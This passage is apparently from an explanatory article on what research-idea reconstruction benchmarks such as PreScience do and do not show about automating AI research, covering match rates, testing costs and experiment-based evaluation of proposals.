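A rising reconstruction score would then be informative, because a model doesn't need to be more original than people to speed up AI research. If it could reliably propose today what human researchers would otherwise publish next year, and other agents could carry out the work, the field would move faster. Wen and colleagues suggest that compression cost could help forecast when automating idea generation becomes feasible, which is probably the strongest reason to keep measuring it.

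Better execution also makes a low match rate less of an obstacle. At 8.2%, a model needs about twelve proposals for each match. At 103 hours each, testing all twelve would take experts more than 1,200 hours. Agents could test them in parallel, so picking the right one in advance would matter less. This would work best where experiments are cheap, since testing twelve proposals for training very large models might cost too much.

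A higher score would not show that a model can choose worthwhile problems without people supplying a bibliography or topic. The OpenAI result doesn't show this either, because people gave the agents their tasks. A higher score also would not show that the model could replace people in the long run. Most targets come from human researchers who keep producing new directions, and a model could predict their next step well but be poor at producing new directions without them.

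A flat score would be weak evidence against rapid automation. GPT-5.2 scored no higher than GPT-5 on PreScience, and a model could also advance the field with good ideas that people would not have had, which these tests would count as misses.

Testing ideas by experiment can reward those that work, whether or not anyone has published them. Yu and colleagues gave proposals from different idea-generating systems to the same experiment agent, on eight machine learning tasks and ten biomedical ones, and compared the test results. Changing only the ideas changed the results. This method needs a task with a clear measure of success, so people still have to choose the problem.
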